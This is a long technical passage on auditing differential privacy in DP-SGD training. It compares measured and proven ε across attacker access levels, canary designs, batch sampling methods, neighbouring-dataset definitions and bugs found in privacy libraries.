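The outsider sets a threshold on the loss. The static attacker trains models on similar data and alters a record until those models get it badly wrong. The adaptive attacker designs each new record so that training on it changes the loss on a separate test record. The gradient attacker picks parameters that ordinary training hardly changes, pushes half of them up and half down, and looks for that pattern in every update.

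The strongest attacker also fills the dataset with random inputs and labels them with the untrained network's predictions. The network already fits these perfectly, so their gradients are close to zero. A learning rate of zero then stops the noise from changing the model, which keeps the gradients small. The proof allows all of this, although nobody would train a useful model this way.

Nasr and colleagues' poisoning attack did only slightly better with every intermediate model than with the final model alone, and they concluded that the final model leaks almost as much as the whole sequence. But their attack used the extra models only to compute the average or largest loss on the canary. That score ignores the direction of each update, which carries most of the evidence.

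Most of the protection that ordinary data seemed to give people came from weaknesses of the 2021 audit, such as its looser conversion of error counts. The jump in the last row looked like evidence that the gradients of other records hide the canary, but the 2023 audit by Nasr, Hayes and colleagues came close to the budget on ordinary CIFAR-10 images with the same access.

### Worst-case starting parameters

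A similar correction followed for attackers who see only the final model. The proof for DP-SGD holds for any starting parameters, so an auditor may choose them. Annamalai and De Cristofaro started from a network trained without privacy on data similar to the private set. For MNIST they used half of the images, and for CIFAR-10 they used CIFAR-100 followed by half of CIFAR-10. A network that already classifies ordinary images well produces small gradients for them, so the gradient of a blank canary image stands out.

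They then trained 200 networks privately from those parameters on the other half of the data, 100 with the canary and 100 without, and compared the final losses on the canary. The attacker saw no intermediate models and inserted no gradients. The table shows the measured ε, averaged over five repetitions.

| Dataset | Starting parameters | Proven ε = 1 | Proven ε = 2 | Proven ε = 4 | Proven ε = 10 |
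|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Random | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 3.41 |
| MNIST | Pre-trained | 0.08 | 0.54 | 1.89 | 6.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pre-trained | 0.00 | 0.18 | 1.43 | 4.96 |

On MNIST, the average length of the clipped gradients at the first private step fell from 1.00 to 0.51 as pre-training increased from zero to five passes over the data, and the measured ε roughly doubled. With only 1,000 private records and a proven ε of 10, the measured ε reached 7.21 on MNIST and 6.95 on CIFAR-10.

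Most of the remaining gap comes from the margin allowed for chance. At ε = 10, an attack as strong as the proof allows has μ = 2. With a threshold halfway between the two averages, it makes about 16 errors in 100 runs on each side. After the Clopper–Pearson margin is added, the Gaussian formula turns those counts into an ε of about 6.3. The same calculation gives about 1.6 at a proven ε of 4. The MNIST audit measured slightly higher values, 6.48 and 1.89, probably because Annamalai and De Cristofaro picked the best threshold on the same scores. Their attack on the final MNIST model was therefore about as good as any attack could be. On CIFAR-10 they measured 4.96, a shortfall that the margin doesn't fully explain and that disappears when the dataset is small.

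These networks trained on the full dataset at every step, so the canary was included in every update. Most developers use random batches, and Annamalai and De Cristofaro leave open whether an audit of the final model can be tight in that case.

Attackers can also exploit the starting parameters in practice, because developers often download a pre-trained model and fine-tune it on private data. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) found that an attacker who tampers with the pre-trained model can cause leakage close to the proven ε, just by querying the fine-tuned model. They conclude that budgets above 8 are unsafe when the developer cannot trust the source of the model.

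### When hiding the intermediate models provably helps

A developer can usually keep the intermediate models secret. Modi and colleagues point out that if the developer computes the gradients and publishes no checkpoints, every attacker sees only the final model. For some kinds of training, this secrecy provably lowers ε.

The proofs need a convex loss, one shaped like a bowl without separate valleys. They also need it to be smooth, so that its gradient never changes abruptly. If M is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change, a gradient step with a learning rate η of at most 2/M never moves two models further apart. *Mitigating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy* (2025) states this standard result together with a stronger one. If the loss also curves upward everywhere at a rate of at least m, and η is below 2/M, each step shrinks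 the distance between two models by at least the factor

$$c = \max\{|1-\eta m|,\ |1-\eta M|\} < 1 .$$

Suppose that training uses Alice's record only at the first step. Two runs, one with her record and one without, then differ by a limited distance. Every later step applies the same rule to both models, so the distance cannot grow, but each step adds fresh noise. After T steps, μ has fallen from 1/σ to at most 1/(σ√T), which is a drop from 1 to at most 0.1 when σ = 1 and T = 100. Feldman and colleagues introduced this effect in 2018 as privacy amplification by iteration. A record used near the end gets little of this protection, because few noisy steps follow it.

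If the steps shrink distances, even a record that takes part in every step has limited influence on the final model. In the simplest case, a quadratic loss with c = 0.9 and σ = 10, the influence of old steps fades and μ never exceeds

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{1-c}} \approx 0.44 .$$

The standard proof assumes the attacker sees the model after every step, and it gives μ = 1 after 100 steps and μ = 10 after 10,000. If their loss functions had this shape, developers could train for as long as they liked without further weakening privacy.

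*Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (2026) compares the two main families of proofs. The first, amplification by iteration, requires gradients of limited length and training steps that do not move two models farther apart. Its bound on ε rises and then levels off. The second, privacy-loss dynamics, requires a smooth loss that curves upward everywhere, and its bound levels off exponentially fast.

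Neural network losses are not convex. Training can take two nearly identical networks to different minima, so a small difference caused by Alice's record may grow instead of fading. *Privacy of the last iterate in cyclically-traversed DP-SGD on nonconvex composite losses* (Kong and Ribero, 2024) proves privacy bounds for the final model without assuming convexity, for training that clips gradients and goes through the data in a fixed order. The bounds still require small steps and a smooth loss, which rules out many common networks, such as those whose activation functions have a sharp corner.

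### A loss for which secrecy does not help

No proof can show that hiding the intermediate models reduces leakage for every loss. *It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) constructs a non-convex loss for which the final model leaks as much as all the models from training together. The model has one parameter, and at every step the gradient update stores in it the information an attacker would otherwise collect from the intermediate models.

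1. It splits the current parameter into a running total, held in the higher digits, and the latest noisy gradient sum, held in the lower digits.
2. It computes the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for that noisy sum, the best possible score for one step.
3. It adds the result to the running total and erases the noisy sum, so the next step can write a new one.

Clipping limits how much each record can contribute, so the loss spreads the update over all the records in the batch. Annamalai used a dataset of ten billion zeros, plus a canary with the value 1. After training, the attacker reads the total from the final parameter and gets the same score as an attacker who saw every step.

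Annamalai ran the program 5,000 times on each of two neighboring datasets, with sampling rates of 10% and 1%. The measured ε matched the proven ε at values of 1, 2, 4 and 10. These measurements don't account for sampling error, but the full trade-off curve between false positives and false negatives also matched the curve for an attacker who sees every intermediate model.

The result rules out a general theorem that secrecy always helps. Annamalai notes that secrecy may still give extra protection for the losses that developers use, if those losses have some unknown property that allows it.

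### Audits that see only the final model

Audits of real networks give mixed results, depending on how often the canary takes part in training. In *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024) used a gradient canary, fixed before training, with its full length C in one parameter. The attacker compared that parameter's first and last values.

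When the canary entered all 250 training steps, the audit was tight on CIFAR-10 for both a convolutional network and a ResNet, so keeping the intermediate models secret gave no protection. An earlier type of audit, based on the loss on a mislabelled image, had left a gap between measured leakage and the budget at the same level of access, so that gap came from a weak attack.

Small networks are harder to audit this way. On a housing dataset, with a 68-parameter network, ordinary gradients interfered with the canary, and choosing a parameter at random no longer worked well. The audit became nearly tight again when the attacker first simulated the training and picked the parameter that changed least.

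Cebere and colleagues then inserted the canary only at every 5th or 25th step and trained for 5 or 25 times as long. The canary was still inserted 250 times, so the proven ε stayed the same, but the measured ε fell further below it as insertions became rarer. The extra steps add noise but no signal. If the canary does not affect the ordinary gradients, μ falls by a factor of √5 or 5, and a run with a proven ε of 10 would have a measured ε of about 3.9 or 1.6.

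This protection holds only if ordinary gradients do not depend on the canary. The proof must cover the case where they do, because a canary that changes the model early in training may affect every later gradient.

Cebere and colleagues simulated a model with one parameter to find out how much steering could achieve. The canary entered at the first step only, and 24 ordinary steps followed. They chose the most damaging loss they could devise, in which every ordinary gradient was as large as clipping allows and its direction depended on whether the parameter was above or below C/2. After the first step, C/2 is the threshold that best separates runs with the canary from runs without it, so the later steps preserved the evidence of the canary.

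When batches were large relative to the noise, the measured ε was the same after 25 steps as after one. With small batches, the noise sometimes pushed the parameter across the threshold and ε fell, but it levelled off above zero. Under a convex loss, ε would have kept falling towards zero.

Developers who train privately tend to use large batches. The CIFAR-10 classifier of De and colleagues had far more images per batch, relative to its noise, than the noisiest case in the main results, a batch of 16 with σ = 8. In that setting, a loss as damaging as the simulated one would probably remove all the benefit of secrecy. Cebere and colleagues think it unlikely that a real record could steer training on ordinary data in this way, but nobody has proved it impossible.

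### Estimating the leakage of the final model

*The Last Iterate Advantage* offers an estimate for networks that no proof covers. It assumes that every loss is linear in the parameters, which means that each record's gradient stays the same throughout training. The final model is then the starting point plus a sum of fixed gradients and noise. In the canary's direction, the attacker has to tell apart

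$$P = \mathrm{Binomial}(T,q) + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2T) \quad\text{and}\quad Q = \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2T).$$

The binomial term is the number of training steps that included the canary. A privacy accountant can compute the exact ε for this pair of distributions. The result is a theorem for linear losses and a heuristic for neural networks.

The team chose linear losses because known attacks work best when the canary's gradient is constant and independent of the other gradients. In effect, the attacker can use only the plain sum of the projection scores rather than the stronger likelihood ratio. Secrecy would therefore lower ε by about 1.6 in the earlier example with a sampling rate of 1%, σ = 1 and 10,000 steps.

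If the canary takes part in every step, the binomial term is T, and the heuristic gives μ = √T/σ, the same value as the standard proof. This agrees with the two audits that found leakage close to the budget using only the final model, where the canary also took part in every step.

The team tested the heuristic on a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and on the language model Gemma 2, fine-tuned on PersonaChat. The ResNet audits used 512 models trained with the canary and 512 trained without it.

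| Model | Average batch | Proven ε | Heuristic ε | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 4,096 | 8 | 6.34 | 1.7 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 512 | 12 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 256 | 14 | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2, PersonaChat | 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2, PersonaChat | 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2, PersonaChat | 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

As the batches shrink, the proven ε rises steeply while the heuristic and measured values hardly change. Model quality also stays about the same, at 78% to 80% accuracy for the ResNet. The team suggests that large batches, which take a lot of compute, may not be necessary for privacy. A developer who followed this advice would replace a guarantee of ε = 8 with one of 14 or 26 and rely on the heuristic for assurance of any stronger protection.

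The team built several examples in which the final model leaks more than the heuristic predicts. Most of them use a regulariser, which is a penalty on the parameters. DP-SGD does not need to clip the penalty's gradient because the penalty does not depend on the private data.

- One penalty resets the model to zero at each step, so the final model reflects only the last step. The heuristic ε does not always grow with the number of steps, so a single step can leak more than the heuristic allows for the whole run.
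- A weaker penalty halves the model at each step. With three steps, a sampling rate of 10% and σ = 1, the true ε at δ = 0.000001 is at least 2.274, while the heuristic gives 2.222. Over a wide range of settings, violations of this kind never exceeded 3%.
- An artificial penalty copies each parameter into the next position at every step and multiplies it by a large constant. The final model then contains a noisy record of every step, and the standard proof is almost exact.
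- Without any penalty, a malicious dataset can make the model store its own history. The measured ε then matches the standard proof.

The small violations suggest that the heuristic is a fair approximation for simple convex losses. The large ones require a model that stores its own training history, as Annamalai's does, and the team considers them too contrived to occur in practice. None of the team's audits of realistic training exceeded the heuristic, but the leakage they measured was only about a third of the heuristic's value or less, so they could not have detected a moderate error.

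### Ordinary records and crafted canaries

Audits with natural records give the lowest figures but are the least conclusive. In the 2021 comparison, the outsider who tested random CIFAR-10 images at a proven ε of 4 had a true positive rate of 1.7% and a false positive rate of 0.2%. The ratio of these rates alone suggests an ε of about 2.1, but the certified value was only 0.31 because the attack produced about 17 true positives and 2 false positives in 1,000 trials each. The same rates over 100,000 trials each would have certified about 1.95. Much of this gap therefore comes from the small number of trials and isn't evidence that natural records are safe.

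On MNIST, the same attack did no better than chance. Nasr and colleagues suggest that the digits resemble one another so closely that adding or removing one hardly changes the model. Crafted records leaked more than random ones on all three datasets.

The audits by Modi and colleagues show that the choice of canary affects measured leakage even among unusual records. An average over random records can also hide much greater leakage for a few people, such as a patient with a rare disease.

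The other records in the dataset also affect measured leakage, at least when the attacker sees only the final model. In the audits for *The Last Iterate Advantage*, a gradient canary among real CIFAR-10 images gave an ε far below the heuristic. When all the other gradients were replaced with zeros, the measured ε came close to the heuristic except in very short runs. This setup took little compute, so the program could be run 100,000 times with the canary and 100,000 times without it. Crafted images also gave a higher measured ε when the other images were blank.

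In these audits, which hide the intermediate models, image canaries reveal more leakage than gradient canaries on real data. The reverse is true when auditors can see every update. The attack on the image canary uses only the final loss, so hiding the intermediate models doesn't weaken it. Cebere and colleagues got tight results with gradient canaries on real data, but they inserted their canary at every step, whereas these audits inserted the gradient canary at a random sample of steps.

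An attacker who sees every update can measure the canary's effect before later training disturbs it, while one who has only the final model must find the same signal after thousands of further updates from other people's records. Limited access and ordinary data therefore reinforce each other, and an audit that changes both at once cannot separate their effects.

### How much of the gap is real

Actual leakage is known to be below the budget where someone has proved a smaller upper bound. Such proofs exist for releasing only the final model under suitable convex losses. They also exist for single records in a fixed dataset, where per-instance analysis can show that a person's ε is far below the budget even if the attacker sees every training step. However, a bound for one record does not guarantee the same protection for anyone else, and the convex results do not cover most neural networks.

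When a canary takes part in every step of training a large network, audits of the final model alone measure leakage close to the budget, or as close as their number of runs permits, so there is no real gap.

For a neural network trained on random batches and published only after training, it is still unclear why measured leakage is below the budget. The CIFAR-10 network with batches of 4,096 has a proven ε of 8 and a measured ε of 1.7. If the linear heuristic is right, keeping the intermediate models secret lowers the worst case only from 8 to 6.34. The remaining gap of about 4.6 must come from ordinary data, a weak attack or both, and no published experiment separates the two for this network. Its developer can still promise the people in the dataset only an ε of 8.

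## When does measured leakage exceed the budget?

An audited ε should never exceed the proven one. If a developer promises an ε of 0.21 and an auditor shows with 99% confidence that ε is at least 2.8, either the promise is false or the auditor's result is wrong by chance, which happens in at most 1% of such audits.

Auditors can overestimate leakage if their members and non-members come from different sources, if they choose the threshold and compute the bound on the same scores, or if they apply the Gaussian formula to a procedure with a differently shaped trade-off curve. If none of these errors explains the excess, the cause is usually that the code contains a mistake, that the program picks its batches differently from how the proof assumes, or that the developer and the auditor define neighbouring datasets differently.

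### A promised 0.21 and a measured 2.79

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, audited backpropagation clipping, a variant of DP-SGD that Stevens and colleagues had published with its code. DP-SGD clips each example's gradient. This variant instead clips each layer's input and the error signal that comes back through the layer, so the product of the two clipping norms limits the example's gradient for that layer. Stevens and colleagues reported 98.9% accuracy on MNIST with ε = 0.21 at δ = 0.00001, a 30-fold improvement on the state of the art.

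Tramèr and colleagues used only the finished models. They took an MNIST test image, gave it a wrong label, drew a checkerboard pattern in its corner and added it to the training set. They had picked the image from 25 candidates, testing each on 1,000 models, and had used 2,000 more models to choose a loss threshold of 2.64. They discarded these models, then trained 100,000 new ones with the image and 100,000 without it.

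The attack answered "present" for 4,922 of the models trained with the image and for 174 of the others. At ε = 0.21, an attack with that false positive rate could find at most about 216 in 100,000. Even with an error probability of one in ten billion, the Clopper–Pearson limits put the false positive rate below 0.274% and the true positive rate above 4.491%, so

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{0.04491-0.00001}{0.00274} > 2.79 .$$

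Training about 1,000 models, which takes eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claimed privacy budget of 0.21 with 99% confidence. The rest of the training data was ordinary MNIST, so the guarantee failed under realistic conditions as well as in a contrived worst case.

The noise was 4,096 times too small because the developers divided by the batch size, 4,096, once too often. Training code usually averages the loss over the batch, so each example's error signal has already been divided by 4,096 when the program clips it. Clipping therefore allowed one image to change the averaged gradient by up to 0.01, but the developers calculated the noise for a maximum change of 0.01/4,096, or about 0.0000024.

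Tramèr and colleagues suggest a simple check for this kind of error. If one example can move the batch gradient by at most s, a batch of 4,096 examples cannot produce a gradient longer than 4,096 × s. The program's gradients exceeded this limit. Stevens and colleagues acknowledged the mistake and began increasing the noise, which lowers accuracy considerably. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier projects with very similar errors.

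### Small errors need tight audits

An audit exposes an error only if its lower bound rises above the promised ε, so a loose audit misses most errors. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* audits a program that mistakenly divides each gradient by the batch size before clipping it. The paper's one-run audit, with access to every update, refuted every budget tested, while an earlier method refuted only the small ones.

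Nasr and colleagues caught subtler mistakes with their step-by-step audit, including noise of the wrong scale, biased noise, and clipping after averaging. Clipping after averaging limits the length of the average to C but doesn't limit one record's influence on it. A record with a very large gradient can reverse the average's direction and so move it by up to 2C, whereas the proof allows only C divided by the batch size. In one case, the program reported an ε of 1.27 when the true value was 1.57. An audit has to measure at least 81% of the true leakage to detect that error, and most of the audits of finished models described earlier measure far less.

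A statistical audit of a whole program can show that the program leaks too much, but the developer still has to find the faulty line.

### Replaying a program on a neighbouring dataset

*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) introduces Re:cord-play, a tool that inspects a program's internals. A typical private program alternates between ordinary code and a few noise-adding functions, such as the Gaussian mechanism. Only the inputs to those functions should depend on the private data, and by no more than a declared amount, called the sensitivity. Re:cord-play checks this by running the program twice.

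1. Run the program on a dataset and record every call to a noise-adding function, with its settings, its input, its output and the state of the random number generator.
2. Run the program again on a neighbouring dataset, but make each noise-adding function return the output from the first run.
3. Compare the two runs. The program should make the same calls in the same order, and any value that the developer has marked as public should be identical.
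4. Measure how far apart the two inputs to each function are, and compare the distance with the declared sensitivity.

Suppose a program counts its records, doubles the count and adds noise calibrated to a sensitivity of 1. With three records in one dataset and four in the other, the values before noise are 6 and 8. They differ by 2, so the declared sensitivity is wrong, and the tool reports the call where this happened. The test needs no confidence interval because it compares two numbers. Small synthetic datasets, such as 200 rows and two columns, are enough, so developers can run it with their other software tests.

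If the developer does not trust a noise-adding function, the tool can also run that function many times on the two recorded inputs, estimate its privacy loss and combine the estimates into an ε for the program. This takes much less computation than rerunning the whole program for every sample.

Cebere and colleagues examined 12 open-source libraries and reported 13 violations. The table gives examples.

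| Library | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SmartNoise SDK (covariance) | The code limits extreme values, then computes on the original data | One outlier can move the result arbitrarily far |
| Diffprivlib (linear regression) | The sensitivity uses only a feature's lower bound | For a feature between 0 and 10, the code uses 0 instead of 100 |
| Synthcity (PrivBayes) | A formula for the noise can equal zero | The program may publish exact values |
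| Private-PGM (JAM) | The code understates a sensitivity that should be 4 | Too little noise |
| MOSTLY AI | Two noisy calculations on one column, but only one in the accounts | The real cost is 2ε when the program reports ε |
| dpmm (PrivBayes, AIM) | The code reads the range of values from the private data | One record with a large value changes the range |
| Opacus (DP-SGD) | The code computes the expected batch size from the number of records | The scale of the updates depends on a private number |

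Developers seem to have introduced the JAM error when they moved the algorithm into a new package, since the original research code had the correct value of 4.

The faults differ greatly in severity. A program that adds no noise has no meaningful guarantee. The Opacus fault matters mainly for small datasets. If the divisor grows in proportion to the data, adding one record to 200 changes the scale of the noise by 0.5%, which is enough for an attacker to notice in a model with a million parameters. With 50,000 records the change is only 0.002%. One of the 13 findings, a missing logarithm in SmartNoise SQL's accountant, causes no leakage because it makes the reported ε larger than necessary.

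The team also tested six libraries with infinite values and the special value "not a number". Comparisons with "not a number" are usually false, so a program that clips only values above the limit lets it through unclipped. Only Google's library handled such inputs consistently.

The tool found no violations in the parts of JAX-Privacy, TensorFlow Privacy, PipelineDP, OpenDP and Google's clustering code that the team tested. This result covers only the datasets and program paths tested. The team also stopped at the first bug in each implementation, so the faulty libraries may contain more bugs.

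### Shuffled batches, random-batch budgets

A program can clip correctly, add the right amount of noise and still exceed its budget if it picks its batches differently from how the privacy proof assumes. The standard accountant assumes Poisson sampling, which requires random access to the whole dataset and produces batches of varying size, which run slowly on modern hardware. Many developers therefore shuffle the data, cut it into equal batches and go through them in order, but report the ε for Poisson sampling.

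*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua et al., 2024) shows that shuffling can leak more than Poisson subsampling. The paper studies a simplified DP-SGD that publishes one noisy sum per batch. In its worst case, Alice's record adds +1 to its batch and every other record adds −1. The comparison dataset replaces Alice's record with a blank one that adds 0. Before noise, a batch of B ordinary records sums to −B, Alice's batch sums to −B + 2, and the blank's batch sums to −B + 1.

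With 100 batches, one pass over the data and noise of standard deviation 0.5, Alice's batch stands out from the others by 4 standard deviations and the blank's by 2. Suppose an attacker answers "present" if any batch exceeds −B by more than 7 standard deviations. This happens in 0.135% of runs with Alice and in about one run in 3.5 million without her. The generic formula then gives

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{0.00135-0.00001}{0.000000287} \approx 8.4,$$

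whereas the accountant for Poisson sampling certifies 6.49 at the same noise and number of steps.

Shuffling protects Alice less than Poisson sampling does here because its batches have a fixed size. The record in Alice's place, whether hers or a substitute, takes a slot that an ordinary record would have filled, which shows the attacker which batch to examine. Under Poisson sampling, the other records enter a batch regardless of whether Alice does, so their sum doesn't help the attacker locate her. She is also in no batch at all in 37% of passes.

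Chua and colleagues conjecture that their datasets are the worst case but have not proved it, so their figure is only a lower bound. Muthu Selva Annamalai and colleagues describe tight upper bounds for shuffled DP-SGD as an open problem, so a developer who shuffles cannot report an exact ε.

The same team audited the simplified mechanism with the likelihood-ratio score described earlier. In a billion simulated runs with 100 batches, they measured an ε of 8.96 at σ = 0.5, 4.01 at σ = 1 and 1.44 at σ = 1.5, compared with Poisson figures of 6.49, 0.73 and 0.30. With enough runs, the measurements matched Chua and colleagues' lower bound, and they never exceeded it.

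They then took 101 combinations of noise, batch and epoch settings from two published studies of private training. De and colleagues state that they shuffled their image data and reported budgets calculated for Poisson sampling. Li and colleagues' code for language models uses a data loader that shuffles. The measured ε exceeded the published one in two-thirds of the settings. The table shows the largest gap for each dataset.

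| Dataset | Noise multiplier | Batches per pass | Published ε | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places-365 (images) | 1.00 | 440 | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 3.00 | 11 | 6.24 | 6.39 |
| SST-2 (text) | 0.79 | 117 | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| QNLI (text) | 0.87 | 195 | 3.00 | 10.60 |
| MNLI (text) | 0.73 | 781 | 3.00 | 12.73 |
| Persona-Chat (text) | 0.82 | 254 | 2.99 | 11.08 |

These figures come from running the simplified mechanism with the published settings, not from attacks on the published models. They show that the Poisson budget is not a valid guarantee for shuffled training with those settings, but not that anyone could extract that much from the models. The team also chose thresholds on the same scores, which might explain the small CIFAR-10 gap but not a factor of three or four.

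The audit of real DP-SGD used small networks trained for one pass over 10,000 records. The attacker inserted the canary's gradient in one batch and the opposite gradient once in each of the other batches. With batches of 100 on Fashion-MNIST, the measured values were 3.46, 4.66 and 5.78 for promised budgets of 1, 2 and 4. With batches of 1,000, the measured value slightly exceeded the budget in some settings but not in others, possibly because the gradients of the other records disturb the score. When the attacker could insert only the canary, the measured value was below the Poisson budget in every setting. The guarantee must also hold against stronger attacks, so this result does not show that the Poisson budget is correct.

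The number of models an auditor needs depends on the claim being tested. At a promised ε of 1, the error rates from 1,000 models already fell below the exact trade-off curve for Poisson sampling. That proves the program did not sample as the accountant assumed, but not that ε is above 1, since the curve for (1, 0.00001) lies well below the exact one. Refuting the budget itself took 10,000 models and false positive rates under 5%.

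Some programs shuffle even less thoroughly. With very large datasets, they may shuffle only within a small buffer of records at a time, so a record near the start of the file can land only in the first few batches. On 10,000 shopping records with a promised ε of 0.2, the audit measured 0.31 with full shuffling and 1.12 with a buffer of 1,000 records. Other programs form the batches first and then shuffle their order, which keeps the same records together in every pass. An attacker who controls the dataset can then choose the other records in Alice's batch so that their gradients identify it. At the same promised ε, the audit measured 1.86 with this mistake and 0.28 without it. In public code for non-private training, the team found about 290 files that batch before shuffling and 10,800 that shuffle first.

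They advise developers to avoid shuffling until someone proves tighter guarantees for it. Balls-in-bins sampling, a recent alternative, may combine efficient batches with provably tight bounds.

### Replacing a record instead of removing it

The measured ε can also exceed a correct budget when the audit and the budget compare different pairs of datasets. An add/remove budget limits what the model reveals about whether Alice's record was in the data. If the attacker already knows that she was a patient at the hospital and wants her diagnosis, the relevant datasets both contain a record for Alice, with different contents.

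Replacing a record is harder to hide than adding or removing one. Removing a record moves DP-SGD's gradient sum by at most C. Replacing it can move the sum by 2C, if the old and new versions have gradients of length C in opposite directions. When the record takes part in every step, this doubles μ. A training run with μ = 1 for addition or removal has an ε of about 4.4 at δ = 0.00001, which rises to about 10 for replacement.

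Suppose μ = 1 and the attacker starts from even odds. The attacker can then guess whether Alice took part with at most 69% accuracy. If her two possible diagnoses give opposite gradients, the attacker can guess which one she has with 84% accuracy. This matches the limit for a yes-or-no fact under Kulynych and colleagues' conversion, which starts from the add/remove curve. The budget therefore protects attributes, but less than someone who reads ε as a limit on attribute inference would expect.

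An add/remove guarantee of (ε, δ) implies a replacement guarantee of 2ε, with δ multiplied by 1 + e^ε. For the run above, this gives an ε of 8.8 at a δ of about 0.0008. The exact Gaussian curve gives about 7.7 at that δ, so it is better to calculate the replacement figure directly.

*Beyond Membership* (Pradhan, Jälkö and colleagues, 2026) tested whether attacks can reach this higher leakage. In the strongest setting, the two versions of the record had opposite gradients of full length and all other gradients were zero. Each estimate used 25,000 runs. The measured ε exceeded the add/remove figure and closely followed the replacement figure, whether each step used the record with a probability of 100%, 25% or 6.25%.

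They then used real data. They fine-tuned the last layer of a large pre-trained image network on 500 CIFAR-10 images, training 2,500 models for each estimate, half with one version of a record and half with the other. The attacker saw only the current model at each step, without the earlier ones. The team tried four kinds of replacement:

- a gradient of length C in the parameter that changes least during training, with its sign reversed;
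- an artificial image whose gradient points away from the original's;
- the same image with a different label, chosen for the same effect;
- another natural image with a very different gradient.

The reversed-gradient attack gave the tightest estimates, but all four attacks exceeded the add/remove figure when the sampling rate was high. The changed-label attack is closest to the hospital example, because the attacker knows the record and wants to learn only its label. The input-based attacks weakened at low sampling rates and late in training. For a network trained from scratch on shopping records, they stayed below the add/remove figure, while the reversed-gradient attack still came close to the replacement figure.

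Pradhan and colleagues convert error rates with the Gaussian formula. No one has proved that the formula holds for a final model trained on random batches, so their results at sampling rates below 100% are estimates. At a sampling rate of 100%, a canary with a fixed gradient avoids the problem, because the noise is normally distributed and every training step uses the record.

These experiments do not refute the add/remove budget, because the datasets they compare are not neighbours under that definition. But a developer would be wrong to claim that this budget gives the same level of protection to a label or an attribute. This mistake is easy to make because most privacy libraries, including Opacus, calculate the add/remove budget by default. Cebere and colleagues recommend that libraries make the user specify the definition of neighbouring datasets, as Google's accounting library does.

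### The proven figure can also fall

A better proof can lower a budget without any change to the program. *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?* (Bok, 2026) gives an example for programs that draw a new random batch of fixed size at every step, where neighbouring datasets differ by replacing one record. With this sampling, unlike with shuffling, a record can appear twice in a pass or not at all.

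A Rényi accountant tracks one average of the privacy loss for each order α. Lossless accountants, which compute modern budgets numerically, keep the whole distribution. Converting a Rényi average into an ε loses some information, so researchers generally expect lossless accountants to give the smaller ε. That holds if both accountants start from the same worst case, but Bok shows that their worst cases can differ here.

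For each step, an accountant substitutes a pair of distributions that is at least as easy to tell apart as the outputs from any two neighbouring datasets. The accounting is lossless only if one pair is worst at every point of the trade-off curve. For fixed-size batches under replacement, one pair is worst for evidence in favour of the first dataset and another for evidence in favour of the second. The accountant has to combine them into a bound more pessimistic than either, and this pessimism accumulates over the steps.

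A Rényi accountant can use a single pair of distributions, without splicing, because the pair only has to be the worst case for one average. Bok proves that two-dimensional distributions are enough. Each is a mixture of two Gaussians, one centred at zero and the other elsewhere. The two nonzero centres form an isosceles triangle with zero, so finding the worst case requires searching over only one number.

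The new bound gives a smaller ε than the lossless accountants for a range of training settings, but not all. Where it is smaller, part of the gap between the older proven ε and the audited ε came from the accounting. The new bound also makes audits stricter, because a measured ε between the old and new proven values would once have looked consistent with the budget but would now point to an error.

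## Does low measured leakage show that a model is private?

A measured ε above the budget proves that something is wrong, but a measured ε near zero doesn't prove that the model is private. If an auditor attacks the hospital's model and can show only that ε is at least 0.1, the true value could be 0.1 or 8. The low figure shows only that these attacks found little leakage, so its strength as evidence of privacy depends on how strong the attacks were and which records they targeted.

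### What a failed attack can show

An audit tries only a few of the possible records and attacks. Another attempt can raise the highest lower bound found so far but cannot reduce it. For example, Modi and colleagues raised the lower bound they measured for one CIFAR-10 network from 0.47 to 2.93 by using a better canary.

In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB accepted that passing tests against known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) argue in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* that testers should treat a re-identification test as a measuring instrument and state its detection limit, the smallest leakage it could have found. For example, a test with a false positive rate of 0.1% on a training set of 1,000 people would raise about one false alarm even if nothing leaked. The model could therefore give away several people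 in every thousand while the test result still looked like chance.

An audit also covers only the attacks known at the time. If a stronger attack appears, a company that runs its model as an online service can restrict access or retrain the model, but a company that has published the model's parameters cannot take them back. A privacy budget covers attacks unknown at the time of release as well, as Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *How to DP-fy Your Data*. However, a large budget limits future attacks as weakly as present ones.

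### Averages hide the most exposed records

Many evaluations of privacy defences run a membership inference attack on a whole dataset and report the share of training records it finds. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) shows how little this share can reveal about any one person's privacy. It gives the example of a program that reports only whether Alice's record is in the data. Alice has no privacy, but if there are 25,000 training records, the attack finds only one of them, or 0.004%, and the program looks even safer as more records are added.

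Real models have a milder form of the same problem. Aerni and colleagues measured the attack's success on each image separately, using 20,000 CIFAR-10 models, each trained without defences on a random half of the images. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack detected training images 4% of the time on average, but detected the most exposed image 99.9% of the time. The most exposed images were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as a boat on land or a photograph of people labelled "truck".

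An average is also the wrong measure under European data protection law, according to the draft guidelines on anonymisation that the EDPB published in July 2026. Brännvall and colleagues explain that the guidelines treat data as anonymous only if the risk of re-identification is insignificant for every individual, and that an attack can count as successful even if it works on only one person.

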